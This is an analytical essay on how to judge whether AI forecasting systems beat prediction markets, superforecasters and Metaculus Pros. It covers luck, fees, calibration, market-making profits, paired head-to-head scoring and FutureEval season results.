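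### Turning $35 into $2 million

The founder who spoke to Astral Codex Ten said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, a gain of about 57,000-fold. If Kalshi's prices were right, a bettor chosen in advance would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever making that gain.

Nobody chose this founder in advance, so Shafer's correction applies. Suppose about 2,900 people had each given a trading bot $35, and everyone except the founder had lost everything. Together they would have turned about $100,000 into $2 million, only a twentyfold gain. We don't know how many people tried something similar, but if the founder's figures are right, thousands would have to have failed for luck to be a plausible explanation.

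The AI would not have needed an extraordinary advantage either. If it made 200 bets a week for 30 weeks, each at a price of 50 cents, it could have multiplied its money 57,000 times by being right 53% of the time. In practice it would have needed to be right more often, because fees reduce profits, money in one bet can't fund another, and large bets move the price.

However, the starting figure of $35 matters. Ville's inequality holds even if the bettor stops at a high point, but not if they start counting at a low point. If the account had begun with $3,500 and fallen to $35 before it recovered, the real gain would be 571-fold. If the founder had added $100,000 along the way, the gain would be less than twentyfold.

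The number of separate wins behind the profit also matters. An AI could turn $35 into $2 million by betting its whole account four times in a row at about 6.5 cents per contract and winning each time. If prices were fair, this would be no likelier than making the same profit any other way, so it would still be evidence that some prices were wrong. But it would be very little evidence of how the AI forecasts in general, and the four wins could have come from a tip. Nechepurenko recounts that in April 2026, US prosecutors charged an army sergeant with using classified information to make about $410,000 from thirteen Polymarket trades.

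A trader can make money reliably without forecasting events well. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a study of 222 million trades by Joshua Della Vedova, in which automated traders earned $133 million while picking winners no better than a coin toss. They profited from how they traded. For example, a bot that offers to buy at 48 cents and sell at 52 cents can earn the difference without any opinion about the event. It would pass the betting test, because 48 cents was not the true chance, but this would not be evidence of foresight. Akey and colleagues likewise found that successful traders tended to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accepted existing offers.

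To turn the founder's story into good evidence of forecasting skill, an outside analyst would need:

- every deposit and withdrawal, on every account the founder ran, including any he abandoned;
- every order, with its time, price, size and fees, and whether the AI posted it or accepted someone else's offer;
- the AI's probability and the midpoint between the buying and selling prices just before each trade, and the same for markets where it decided not to trade;
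- a list of which contracts depended on the same event, and of any trades that a person chose or changed;
- results from a later period, with the dates and rules fixed in advance.

With these records, the analyst could check the gain, run the random-direction test and calculate the score gap. Profits in the later period might be disappointing even if the AI is skilled. When Astral Codex Ten asked the founder of Preseen, the company behind the Kalshi result, whether he could repeat it, he said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and other people with similar systems were competing for the rest. Forecasting tournaments avoid that problem, but luck also has a large effect on their rankings. A Preseen bot came third in one Metaculus Cup and was about 40th partway through the next.

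### How much better could a forecaster be?

An AI can't have a large advantage over a market that is already close to the best possible forecast. When prices are near 50%, an AI that knows the true chances needs a certain number of questions to make a twentyfold gain, roughly 1.5 divided by the average gap between its Brier score and the market's. If that gap is only 0.001, even this AI needs about 1,500 questions.

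Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study co-authored by Daniel Reeves that suggests there is little room for better forecasts. The typical error of prediction markets was only about 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models on American football games, and 6% smaller on film revenues. Perhaps the simple models had already captured most of what anyone could know.

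The post replies that sport is a misleading example, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Even in sport, the market's improvement over the model was half as large as the improvement from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. On Metaculus, where most questions in the comparison are about geopolitics, the Pros beat a forecast of 50% on everything by 0.13 Brier points, while the sports markets beat it by 0.04. Geopolitics is evidently much more predictable than sport, though these scores don't show how much the Pros are still missing.

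Chaos limits how good forecasts can get, but we don't know where that limit is. In a discussion with readers, Astral Codex Ten compared the problem to weather forecasting. Nobody can predict the weather six months ahead, but forecasts for six days ahead have improved a lot since 1990. Astral Codex Ten disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan and gives odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

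The blog also gives rough estimates of how good the best possible AI might be. If AI improved on the best people by as much as the 2010 markets improved on simple models, it would assign an average probability of 54% to events that the market prices at 50% and that do happen. An estimate based on how far chess programs have surpassed grandmasters gives 62%. According to the blog, these are napkin calculations, partly done by AI.

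An improvement from 50% to 54% is easier to detect than it sounds, because the average includes the times when the AI is on the wrong side. A calibrated AI could produce it by forecasting 64% on half of the questions and 36% on the other half. A Kelly bettor using those forecasts would make a twentyfold gain in about 75 independent questions, before fees. With the chess-based estimate, it would take about 25.

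## Is a market price a fair measure of human judgement?

A market price is the point where the last willing buyer meets the last willing seller. It depends on people's beliefs, but also on how much money they have and how much of it they will risk, so two crowds with identical beliefs can produce different prices.

### What goes into a price

Suppose ten traders have $100 each. Six think an event has a 61% chance and four think it has a 10% chance, so their average belief is 40.6%. If each trader stakes the whole $100 on the side they think is underpriced, the price settles at 60 cents, where every yes contract can be matched with a no contract. The six traders' $600 buys 1,000 yes contracts at that price, and the other four's $400 buys 1,000 no contracts at 40 cents each. A newspaper would report a 60% chance, almost 20 points above the traders' average belief.

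*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), a study of Kalshi and Polymarket prices, credits the economist Charles Manski with the general result that a price need not equal the average belief. If all traders bet everything they have, the share who put the chance above the price equals the price. At a price of 60 cents, six in ten traders would therefore put the chance above 60%. The average belief across all traders could then be as low as 36%, if the optimists are barely above 60% and the pessimists are at zero, or as high as 84%, if the optimists are certain and the pessimists are barely below 60%.

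Most people don't bet everything they have. If the same ten traders used the Kelly criterion, a trader with wealth *w* and belief *p* would buy *w*(*p* − *q*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)) contracts at price *q*, or sell them if the number is negative. Purchases and sales balance only when *q* is the wealth-weighted average belief, which here is 40.6 cents. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's more reassuring finding, that prices are usually close to the average belief, depends on this kind of behaviour. But if each optimist had the same beliefs and $900 instead of $100, the price would be 57 cents.

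A Yale study attributes Polymarket's accuracy to the roughly 3% of accounts it classed as skilled, while the majority pays for that accuracy through its losses (Direct Message News, *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts*, 2026). A Polymarket price is therefore closer to the opinion of a skilled minority than to that of the average trader. This makes it harder for an AI to beat, but a poor guide to what people in general believe.

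### How accurate are the prices?

In October 2026, PNAS published a study by Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University of 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and twelve subject areas. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, summarizes the main result as events given a *p*% chance happening about *p*% of the time. According to the abstract of the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, the forecasts were well calibrated early on, when information was still scarce.

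NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language report on the study, adds that the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate later, mainly because traders got better at telling which events would happen. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that prices are hard to beat.

According to the same report, the platforms systematically overestimated the chances of events related to military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events related to elections.

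Le looked at such errors in more detail, using 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts up to the end of 2025. The method is the log-odds equation from the section on added information, with the price as the only ingredient:

log-odds of yes = *a* + *b* × (log-odds of the price).

If prices are calibrated, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%. For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a month before closing, *b* was 1.83, so if *a* is 0, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a chance of about 83%. Polymarket's political prices were also too close to 50%.

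Kalshi's prices were much worse calibrated for politics, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.117, than for any other category, where it was at most 0.022. Political prices had a Brier score of 0.119, of which poor calibration (Murphy's reliability term) contributed 0.024. With hindsight, a program that only corrected these prices could have beaten the market's Brier score by about 0.024, slightly more than Cassi's lead on ForecastBench. ForecastBench doesn't use Kalshi's questions, so this isn't evidence that Cassi's system works by correcting prices.

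The 0.024 figure may not hold for future elections, because the contracts in Le's political data came from only about 850 events. The figure also gives more weight to large trades, which had worse prices on Kalshi. For political trades of more than 100 contracts, *b* was 1.74, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract. Weighting opinions by money seems to have made this measure of human judgement worse. Le did not find a reliable difference between large and small trades on Polymarket.

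An average over many markets can also hide errors in opposite directions. Kalshi's weather prices have an ECE of only 0.016, yet they are too extreme in the last hours before closing and too close to 50% several days earlier. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) describes the same problem on Polymarket, where errors on unlikely temperatures can offset errors on likely ones.

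The best-known error is the favourite–longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found it in more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Buyers lost a lot of money on contracts priced below 10 cents and made small profits on expensive ones. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* estimated that buyers of similarly cheap contracts on Polymarket lost 19 cents per dollar, but the uncertainty interval included zero, and long shots in sport made money.

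The overpricing of unlikely outcomes matters much more for profit than for accuracy. Jonathan Becker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* reports that Kalshi contracts trading at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time, so buyers lost about 16% of their stakes. But a forecaster that replaced 5% with 4.18% would improve its expected Brier score by only 0.00007.

Fees cause part of a buyer's loss on long shots. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows this with a model in which prices would equal the true chances without fees. A one-cent fee takes 20% of a 5-cent stake but only about 1% of a 95-cent stake. A poor return after fees therefore does not always mean that the price was wrong.

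### Some people forecast better than the market

Skilled forecasters sometimes beat the market price. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts and prices from the day before the election for 16 US Senate races. The superforecasters had a better average Brier score than Polymarket, 0.086 against 0.101. Both scores assumed that the Democrat Mary Peltola would win in Alaska, where counting continued for two weeks. Lars Hanson's *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (2026) confirms that assumption, reporting that the Associated Press called the race for her on 17 November.

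Five races account for essentially the whole lead:

| Race (the Democrat won each) | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Score gap in the superforecasters' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |

In all five, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did. It was a good year for the Democrats, who ended up with 56 seats, so anyone who leaned a little further toward them would have gained in the same places. The 16 races therefore amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests. If Iowa alone had gone the other way, the average lead would have fallen from 0.015 to about 0.004.

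Good Judgment, which sells these forecasts, chose to publish the comparison once it knew most of the results. In its favour, it had sent the forecasts to paying subscribers before the election, and it acknowledged that Polymarket did better in Alaska, Maine and Nebraska. It makes a similar claim about 25 central-bank decisions in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*.

The Senate result is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the superforecasters' lead of 0.0173 over market prices on ForecastBench. It also fits *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), which compared markets with polls that combine people's stated probabilities and found that small, select crowds did best in both. So an AI that narrowly beats Polymarket could still be less accurate than the best available human forecast.

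### Making money without better judgement

An AI can make money from human traders without judging events better than they do. Evaluators can check for each of the main ways:

| Source of profit | How it works | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage | Buy yes at 46 cents on one exchange and no at 50 cents on another, and collect $1 whatever happens | Leave out combined positions that pay the same under every outcome |
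| Market making | Offer to buy at 48 cents and sell at 52 | Score the AI's probability against the midpoint of the two offers, instead of counting profit |
| Speed | Trade on news before others have read it | Record the price at the moment of the forecast, and again an hour later |
| Inside information | Trade on a secret | Log everything the AI could read, and leave out questions that somebody can already answer |
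| Close reading of the rules | Notice wording that traders have missed | Mark such questions before they resolve, and score them separately |
| Known biases | Sell overpriced long shots | Run a simple bot that only recalibrates the price |

The Senate race in Kansas shows why the timing of the price matters. Polymarket gave the Democrat, Adam Hamilton, a 38% chance on 26 October and a 53% chance on 2 November. A program that copied the later price would have beaten the earlier one by 0.16 Brier points without any insight. Even when the AI's forecast and the price come from the same minute, the AI may have read the news before traders did. If that same forecast is also more accurate than the price an hour later, getting the news sooner is probably not the explanation.

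But an AI that moves ahead of the market may have judged the news better, not just faster. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* describes a Polymarket contract on whether the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic in 2026. The price was 19% when news broke of an outbreak on a cruise ship, and later fell to 5%. An AI that said 5% on the first day would have anticipated the market by reacting less to the same news everyone else had.

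Inside information is harder to control for, because it affects the price as well as the AI. The same article mentions that Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on María Corina Machado in the hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize. If some of those traders knew the result, an AI that lost to the price did so because it lacked their information, not because it was a worse judge of the candidates. Traders can also profit without forecasting if they tamper with the measurement that settles a bet. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) lists manipulated temperature readings among the recent scandals, along with suspected insider trading on military operations.

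Reading the rules closely, as Gemini did in its bet on executive orders, mostly shows skill at predicting how an exchange will settle a contract. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, written for Good Judgment, Hatch complains about markets that resolve on a technicality unrelated to what people thought they were betting on. Alexander also complains about gamed resolution criteria.

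The recalibrating bot is the most useful control because it is easy to run and works on any set of questions with prices. An evaluator fits *a* and *b* on resolved markets, then freezes them before the test begins. The bot converts each new price into a corrected probability. Suppose a political contract costs 70 cents, and the bot correctly puts the chance at 83%. An AI that forecasts 80% easily beats the price, with an expected score gap of 0.016, but does slightly worse than the bot, whose only information about the contract is its price.

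The bot needs a lot of past data. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a forecasting system whose developers fitted a correction to 178 resolved Polymarket contracts. The results pointed toward the favourite–longshot bias, but the sample was too small to establish it. The bot also needs separate settings for different subjects and time horizons, because a correction that suits political prices would make last-minute weather prices less accurate. A later section covers further problems with the prices of contracts that resolve years from now.

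### What one trade can earn

Suppose an AI correctly gives an event a 56% chance. The best offer to buy is 49 cents and the best offer to sell is 51 cents, so the midpoint is 50. If the AI could buy at the midpoint with no fee, 100 contracts would earn it $6 on average. But it has to pay $51 for them, plus a fee. Kalshi's formula, as Le gives it, is 0.07 × contracts × price × (1 − price), rounded up to the next cent, which comes to $1.75 here. The expected profit is $56 − $51 − $1.75 = $3.25, so the spread and the fee take nearly half of the $6. At these prices, buying is profitable on average only if the event's chance is above 52.75%.

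The AI could avoid the spread by posting its own offer at 49 cents and waiting. It might wait a long time, and people are most eager to accept such an offer when bad news has just arrived. Even so, Becker found that on Kalshi, traders who posted offers earned 1.12% on average, while those who accepted them lost 1.12%. Two AIs with identical forecasts could therefore have quite different returns only because one is more willing to wait.

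The number of contracts for sale limits the profit further. Suppose sellers offer 100 contracts at each of three prices:

| Contracts | Price | Fee | Expected profit at a 56% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 51 cents | $1.75 | +$3.25 |
| Next 100 | 53 cents | $1.75 | +$1.25 |
| Next 100 | 55 cents | $1.74 | −$0.74 |

The AI should stop after 200 contracts, with an expected profit of $4.50. At $4.50 per market, it would need about 222,000 markets to make $1 million, more than the 210,608 Kalshi contracts in Le's data, which cover four and a half years. A very large profit has to come from busier markets, bigger pricing errors, or reinvestment in both. A small profit may mean only that few people wanted to trade.

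Many markets are thinly traded. Half of the Kalshi contracts in Le's data had 47 trades or fewer. The price of a neglected contract may be days old and reflect the views of a handful of people, so beating it takes little skill. *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that markets which match buyers with sellers, as Kalshi and Polymarket do, were less accurate than markets run on Hanson's logarithmic scoring rule, especially on questions with little activity. To account for this, an evaluator can require a minimum number of contracts on offer near the midpoint and report results for busy and quiet markets separately.

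### How many of the traders are people?

Nobody seems to have published a figure for the share of trading that AI systems do. Polymarket's records identify accounts, which it calls wallets, but a person can own several or share one with others. The share of trading that is automated would be a poor estimate, because many bots follow fixed rules and make no forecasts of their own.

There are signs that AI's share of trading is no longer negligible. Besides the founder with the $2 million, Astral Codex Ten mentions a second founder who reported beating Kalshi and Polymarket by around 25%. Both reports are anecdotes about profit, and neither shows how much of the trading is done by AI. In August, de Neufville counted AI agents in five of the top ten places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament that doesn't involve betting money. A crowd average from such a tournament is a human forecast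 only if the organisers leave out the bots.

If AI systems trade on an exchange, beating its price no longer measures a lead over people. Suppose all traders use the Kelly criterion, human traders think an event has a 50% chance, and AI systems that control a quarter of the money think it has a 70% chance. The price is then 55 cents. If 70% is correct, an AI that forecasts 70% has an expected score lead of 0.04 over the human traders' belief but only 0.0225 over the price. Comparing the AI with the price misses almost half of its lead over people, because the price partly reflects AI forecasts.

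The error can also go the other way. If the AI traders share a mistake, they push the price away from what people believe, and a new AI without that mistake can beat the price while being no better than the human traders. An evaluator can't tell which error is occurring without knowing how much money AI systems control and what they forecast. Trading against the price is still a useful test, but to compare an AI with people, an evaluator needs forecasts from identifiable people who answer the same questions at the same time as the AI and without its help.

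## What do head-to-head comparisons on contested questions show?

In a paired comparison, an AI and a group of people forecast the same questions at the same time, and an evaluator averages the difference between their scores. Hard questions then affect both sides equally, and AI traders can't influence the human forecast as they can a market price. Since 2024, Metaculus has run six seasons of such a comparison, now called FutureEval, between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals used to win easily, but in summer 2026 the two teams were almost level.

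### How Metaculus scores the two sides

Metaculus calculates a head-to-head score for each question. If the event happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability).

If the event does not happen, the formula uses the two teams' probabilities for "no". In the earlier Fed example, with the bots at 70% and the Pros at 50%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) = +34 if the Fed cuts, and −51 if it doesn't. The score is the difference between the two teams' log scores, multiplied by 100. A total of 300 points over a season therefore means the outcomes were about 20 times as likely under the bots' forecasts as under the Pros'.

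With more than two forecasters, Metaculus uses the peer score. Its *Scores FAQ* defines this as the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. Suppose three people give an event chances of 40%, 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their peer scores are −55, +6 and +49. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, and each one depends on who else is competing. A bot that averages +15 against other bots might average far less against Pros.

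Most Metaculus tournaments average scores over the whole time a question is open. FutureEval instead uses "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing when the question closes.

### What contested questions contribute

When both sides give the same probability, their scores are equal whatever happens, so the question adds neither evidence about which side is better nor noise. A contested question is one on which the forecasts differ by more than a margin fixed in advance, such as 10 percentage points.

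Using only contested questions barely strengthens a test if the forecasts on the other questions are identical. Suppose 20 of 100 questions are contested, and on those 20 the AI's average lead in Brier score is 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.2. On the other 80, the forecasts are identical. The AI's average lead is then about 1.1 standard errors above zero, whether the test uses all 100 questions or only the 20 contested ones.

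| | All 100 questions | The 20 contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Standard error | 0.009 | 0.045 |
| Average divided by standard error | 1.09 | 1.12 |

The average gap and its standard error are both about five times as large on the contested questions, so the strength of the evidence hardly changes. But the experts have fewer questions to answer, because an evaluator could run an AI on a thousand markets and ask a panel of experts only about those where the AI differs from the price by at least 10 points.

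Questions with small disagreements can usually be dropped too. If the AI's forecast is exactly right, its expected lead in Brier score is the square of the difference between the two forecasts, while the noise is only proportional to the difference. One question with a 20-point disagreement near 50% therefore provides about as much evidence as a hundred questions with 2-point disagreements.

However, mistakes also concentrate in large disagreements. Suppose an AI agrees with the human consensus on 890 questions out of 1,000. On another 100, it differs by 10 points and is exactly right. On the last 10, it misreads the question and is wrong by 50 points, while the consensus is exactly right.

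| Disagreements that count | Expected total score gap |
|---|---|
| Over 5 points | −1.5 |
| Between 5 and 40 points | +1.0 |
| Over 40 points | −2.5 |

An evaluator who had already seen the outcomes could make either side win by choosing the range. The evaluator therefore has to fix the margin, and any rule for leaving out misread questions, before any question resolves. Misreading questions is a real problem for current bots. When Metaculus asked bot makers what others should learn from their experience, one theme was that unusual resolution criteria cause catastrophic misses.

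A margin in percentage points also suits the Brier score better than the log score. Forecasts of 1% and 5% are only 4 points apart, but if the event happens, the head-to-head score is 161, compared with 8 for forecasts of 50% and 54%. *Background*, a technical note from Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, describes a measure of disagreement that allows for this. Before the outcome is known, an evaluator can calculate the peer score each forecaster would get under every possible outcome, and then how widely those scores vary. The measure is zero if everyone agrees.

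For FutureEval, Metaculus gives the Pros a random sample of the bots' questions, with some adjustments to spread out their schedule, instead of selecting contested questions. The Pros therefore spend time on questions where they agree with the bots, but the result applies to typical Metaculus questions and not only to disputed ones.

### Why counting wins misleads

Counting how often each side was closer to the outcome can pick the wrong winner in a paired comparison. Suppose many events each have a 90% chance of happening, people forecast 90%, and an AI forecasts 95%. The AI is closer whenever the event happens, so it wins on 90% of the questions, but its expected Brier score is 0.0925, worse than the people's 0.09.

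In a typical set of ten questions, the AI wins nine by 0.0075 each, for a total of 0.0675, but loses the tenth by 0.0925. Counting wins rewards exaggeration, because a forecaster who thinks an event is likely can nearly always get closer to the outcome by giving a more extreme probability.

The same thing nearly happened in FutureEval's spring 2026 season. The Pros beat the bots on about 63 of the 99 shared questions (64%). If each side were equally likely to win each question, a result at least that lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time, so counting wins alone would have made the Pros clear victors. But the bots won many of their questions by larger margins, and the Pros' average lead was only 1.25 points, which luck could easily explain.

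### Ten Pros against ten bots

When Metaculus launched the series in July 2024, it asked only yes-or-no questions, each open for 24 hours. By spring 2026, it also asked multiple-choice questions and numeric ones, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. That season had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. The Pros answered 99 of these: 63 yes-or-no, 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice.

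Metaculus chooses Pros for their past accuracy and for explaining their reasoning clearly. It chooses the bot team by ranking all the bots on the questions the Pros did not answer and taking the top ten, so a bot can't get onto the team by being lucky on the questions that decide the match. But the questions used for ranking come from the same season as the match, so nobody could have known in January which ten bots to consult.

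For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. For numeric questions, each member gives a probability distribution, and the team's forecast is the average of those distributions.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent when the Pros say 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 44.7% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 45.7% |
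| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 41.9% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 49.9% |

The last column converts each average into probabilities. For example, the bots would score −20 if they gave a 40.9% chance to an event that happened and the Pros gave it 50%. The summer interval is an estimate from the *p*-value of 0.935 that Wilson reported.

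Over the first four seasons, the bots seemed to be falling further behind the Pros. In its report on the second quarter of 2025, which compared the teams on 93 questions, Metaculus suggested that the multiple-choice and numeric questions introduced that year were hard for bots and that the Pros had become better at working as a team. The bots were probably improving too, since one that ran on GPT-4o throughout fell from 4th of 55 to 82nd of 96 as stronger competitors arrived. But the uncertainty intervals were so wide that the real gap might have stayed at about 15 points.

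The series has no score for autumn 2025. By spring 2026 the gap had almost closed, as Wilson (2026) reports in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The change from −20.0 to −1.25 is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck.

The two teams' forecasts also seem to have become more similar. The published intervals imply that the standard deviation of the head-to-head score fell from about 42 points per question to about 18. Against a Pro forecast of 50%, those figures correspond roughly to bot forecasts of 76% and 60%. With fewer strong disagreements, the average score can be measured more precisely, but any remaining lead is also likely to be smaller. If the Pros were 1.25 points better, a test would need about 1,300 questions to have a good chance of detecting it.

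The teams could still differ in skill despite the *p*-value of 0.935, but the intervals limit how large the difference could be. Combining the spring and summer results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives the bots an average of about −1.0, with an interval of −4.1 to 2.1. That interval is equivalent to the bots forecasting between 48% and 51% where the Pros forecast 50%. This calculation is rough because the bots and questions changed between seasons, but it is good evidence that the best bots, as a team, are now close to the Pros on questions of this kind.

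### Individual Pros still rank higher

The Pros look stronger in the individual rankings than in the team scores. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. In spring 2026, nine of them did, and two bots narrowly beat the tenth. In summer 2026, the Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

Part of the explanation may be that the Pros could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in the comments, while the bots couldn't see anyone else's. A Pro's individual score therefore includes some of the benefit of being on a team.

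The rankings also use total points, so a bot can rank lower because it skipped questions. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut had an average peer score of 23.2, which would have put it fifth if Metaculus had ranked by average. It came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. With so few answers, its high average may have been luck, but its low rank doesn't show that its forecasts were worse than those of the Pros above it.

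Adding more bots to a team helps only up to a point. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 in a separate analysis, and larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so a result for "AI" depends heavily on which AI systems the evaluator includes.

The result also depends on the software around the language model. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which search the news once and give a model a short prompt. The best of these placed second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Purpose-built forecasting systems achieved the near-tie with the Pros, so someone who puts the same question to a chatbot may get a worse forecast.

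### AI systems at the top of the Metaculus Cup

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a tournament for people and bots. AFP (October 2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that no AI had won the Cup before. The Cup works differently from FutureEval, though its result looks stronger than the near-tie there.

| | FutureEval | Metaculus Cup |
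|---|---|---|
| Human side | Ten selected Pros | Anyone who enters |
| Questions | 99 shared questions in spring 2026 | About 50 a season |
| Forecast that counts | The last one before closing | All of them, in proportion to how long each stood |
| Result | Average difference between two teams | Ranking of individuals by total points |

The Cup rewards persistence as well as accuracy. Under Metaculus's usual tournament rules, a forecaster scores zero on any question it skips and for the time before its first forecast. A good forecaster therefore gains by answering every question early and updating often, which is much easier for software than for a person with a job. De Neufville writes that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Cup question, an agent from Preseen, the company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it monitored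 Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

These advantages matter to anyone who wants up-to-date forecasts on many subjects, but they don't show that an AI would give a better probability than an expert who had read the same material.

Both human and bot entrants may also learn from the crowd's forecast once it appears. Metaculus hides it at the start of many tournament questions because people could otherwise get decent scores by copying it.

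Luck matters more in the Cup than in the team match, because the Cup has fewer questions and its result is a ranking. On 20 August, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, people held second and third place, and another bot was fifth with 533. A single miss could have erased laertes's 128-point lead over fifth place. If one forecaster stays at 95% and the field stays at 80% for as long as a question is open, that forecaster loses 139 points when the event doesn't happen.

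AI systems could also have taken the top two places without being better than the best people. At that stage, bots held five of the top ten places. If those ten entrants were equally skilled and finished in random order, bots would take the top two places 22% of the time. In the spring Cup, people came first and second and a bot came third, which Astral Codex Ten interpreted as "a statistical dead heat". That description also fits the summer result, which is decent evidence that the best AI systems are among the best competitors but weak evidence that they are better than the best people.

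### Forecasting the Federal Reserve

Markets, superforecasters and AI systems all forecast interest-rate decisions, so the three can be compared. In the *Financial Times* backtest mentioned earlier, an AI system was about as accurate as the market. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper concluded that the system lacked "the judgment to see where the market errs".

The newspaper has been more positive about superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data* quotes an article by Joel Suss, a *Financial Times* data journalist, who found that they were 30% more accurate on average than futures markets on the Fed's decisions in 2024 and 2025. Suss wrote that their lead was "looking less fluky as time goes on". Good Judgment's *Featured > Monetary Policy Radar* quotes him as reporting that they also led in 2023. Just before the Fed's December 2025 meeting, Good Judgment's *Superforecasting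 the Fed* said that superforecasters would finish about twice as accurate as both futures and Polymarket if the Fed cut rates as expected.

Like skill scores, these percentages can make small differences sound large, because most decisions are nearly certain shortly beforehand. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters' forecast was 100% and the market's was in the low 90s, which gave the superforecasters a lead of less than 0.01 in Brier score. If the Fed had surprised everyone, their score would have been 1 and the market's about 0.85.

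A forecaster who is more confident than the market will beat it most of the time, even when the extra confidence is a mistake, as in the 95% example above. The superforecasters' record therefore can't show that their extra confidence was justified until it includes some surprises. The AI backtest began with November 2024, and the Fed normally meets eight times a year, so the test covered only about a dozen decisions, few of which were seriously in doubt.

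Good Judgment does offer evidence from one contested question, where the outcome was not nearly certain. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices moved sharply toward an end to the Fed's rate increases. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. However, this is a single episode, and Good Judgment chose it.

Good Judgment's comparison with Polymarket on central banks is better designed. It covers all 25 recent meetings of four central banks for which both sides had forecasts, and it compares forecasts made at the same time. Good Judgment therefore could not pick only the meetings where it did well, although it still chose which kind of question to test.

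Superforecasters beat the market on the Fed and the AI only equalled it, but this doesn't establish that superforecasters beat AI. That conclusion would require all three to have forecast the same meetings at the same moments, whereas the AI's forecasts came from a backtest and the superforecasters made theirs live, over a different period. The AI also relied heavily on market prices, so it rarely disagreed with the market by much. A test in which the AI couldn't see the prices would show more about its own judgement.

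### Is the contest fair?

FutureEval addresses much of Good Judgment's objection to ForecastBench, because its Pros answer new questions every season and can talk to each other. In July 2026, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human comparison up to date and noted that the Pros had led "by a large margin" every time. In September, Metaculus published the spring result, which ended that run.

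In spring 2026, the Pros had three days for each question, while the bots had the last hour and a half of that period. But a Pro who forecast on the first day and didn't return would have missed two days of news. Giving both sides the same number of hours wouldn't make the contest equal, because a bot can read far more in 90 minutes than a person can. An equal budget might be fairer, but it would favour the AI. Alexander says that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

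The Pros can also use AI. Metaculus mentioned better AI research tools as one possible reason for their improvement in 2025, though the Pros it asked said that learning to work together had helped them more. So FutureEval compares AI with people who have some help from AI. If the bots eventually win, that will be a stronger result than beating people without AI tools. But while the teams are level, we can't tell how well the Pros would do without AI.

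The website's design can also affect scores. Bots submit numeric forecasts through a programming interface, but people have to click on a screen. Some bot makers used the interface to put all their probability on whole numbers when only whole numbers were possible, which raised their scores without making their forecasting better. Metaculus now converts such questions to a different format when it notices the problem.

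FutureEval counts only the forecast standing when a question closes, so it doesn't measure how well each side responds to news over weeks or months. The Cup does measure this, but its scores also depend on forecasters' willingness to keep checking. An evaluator could separate the two by asking both sides for a new forecast on the same fixed dates.

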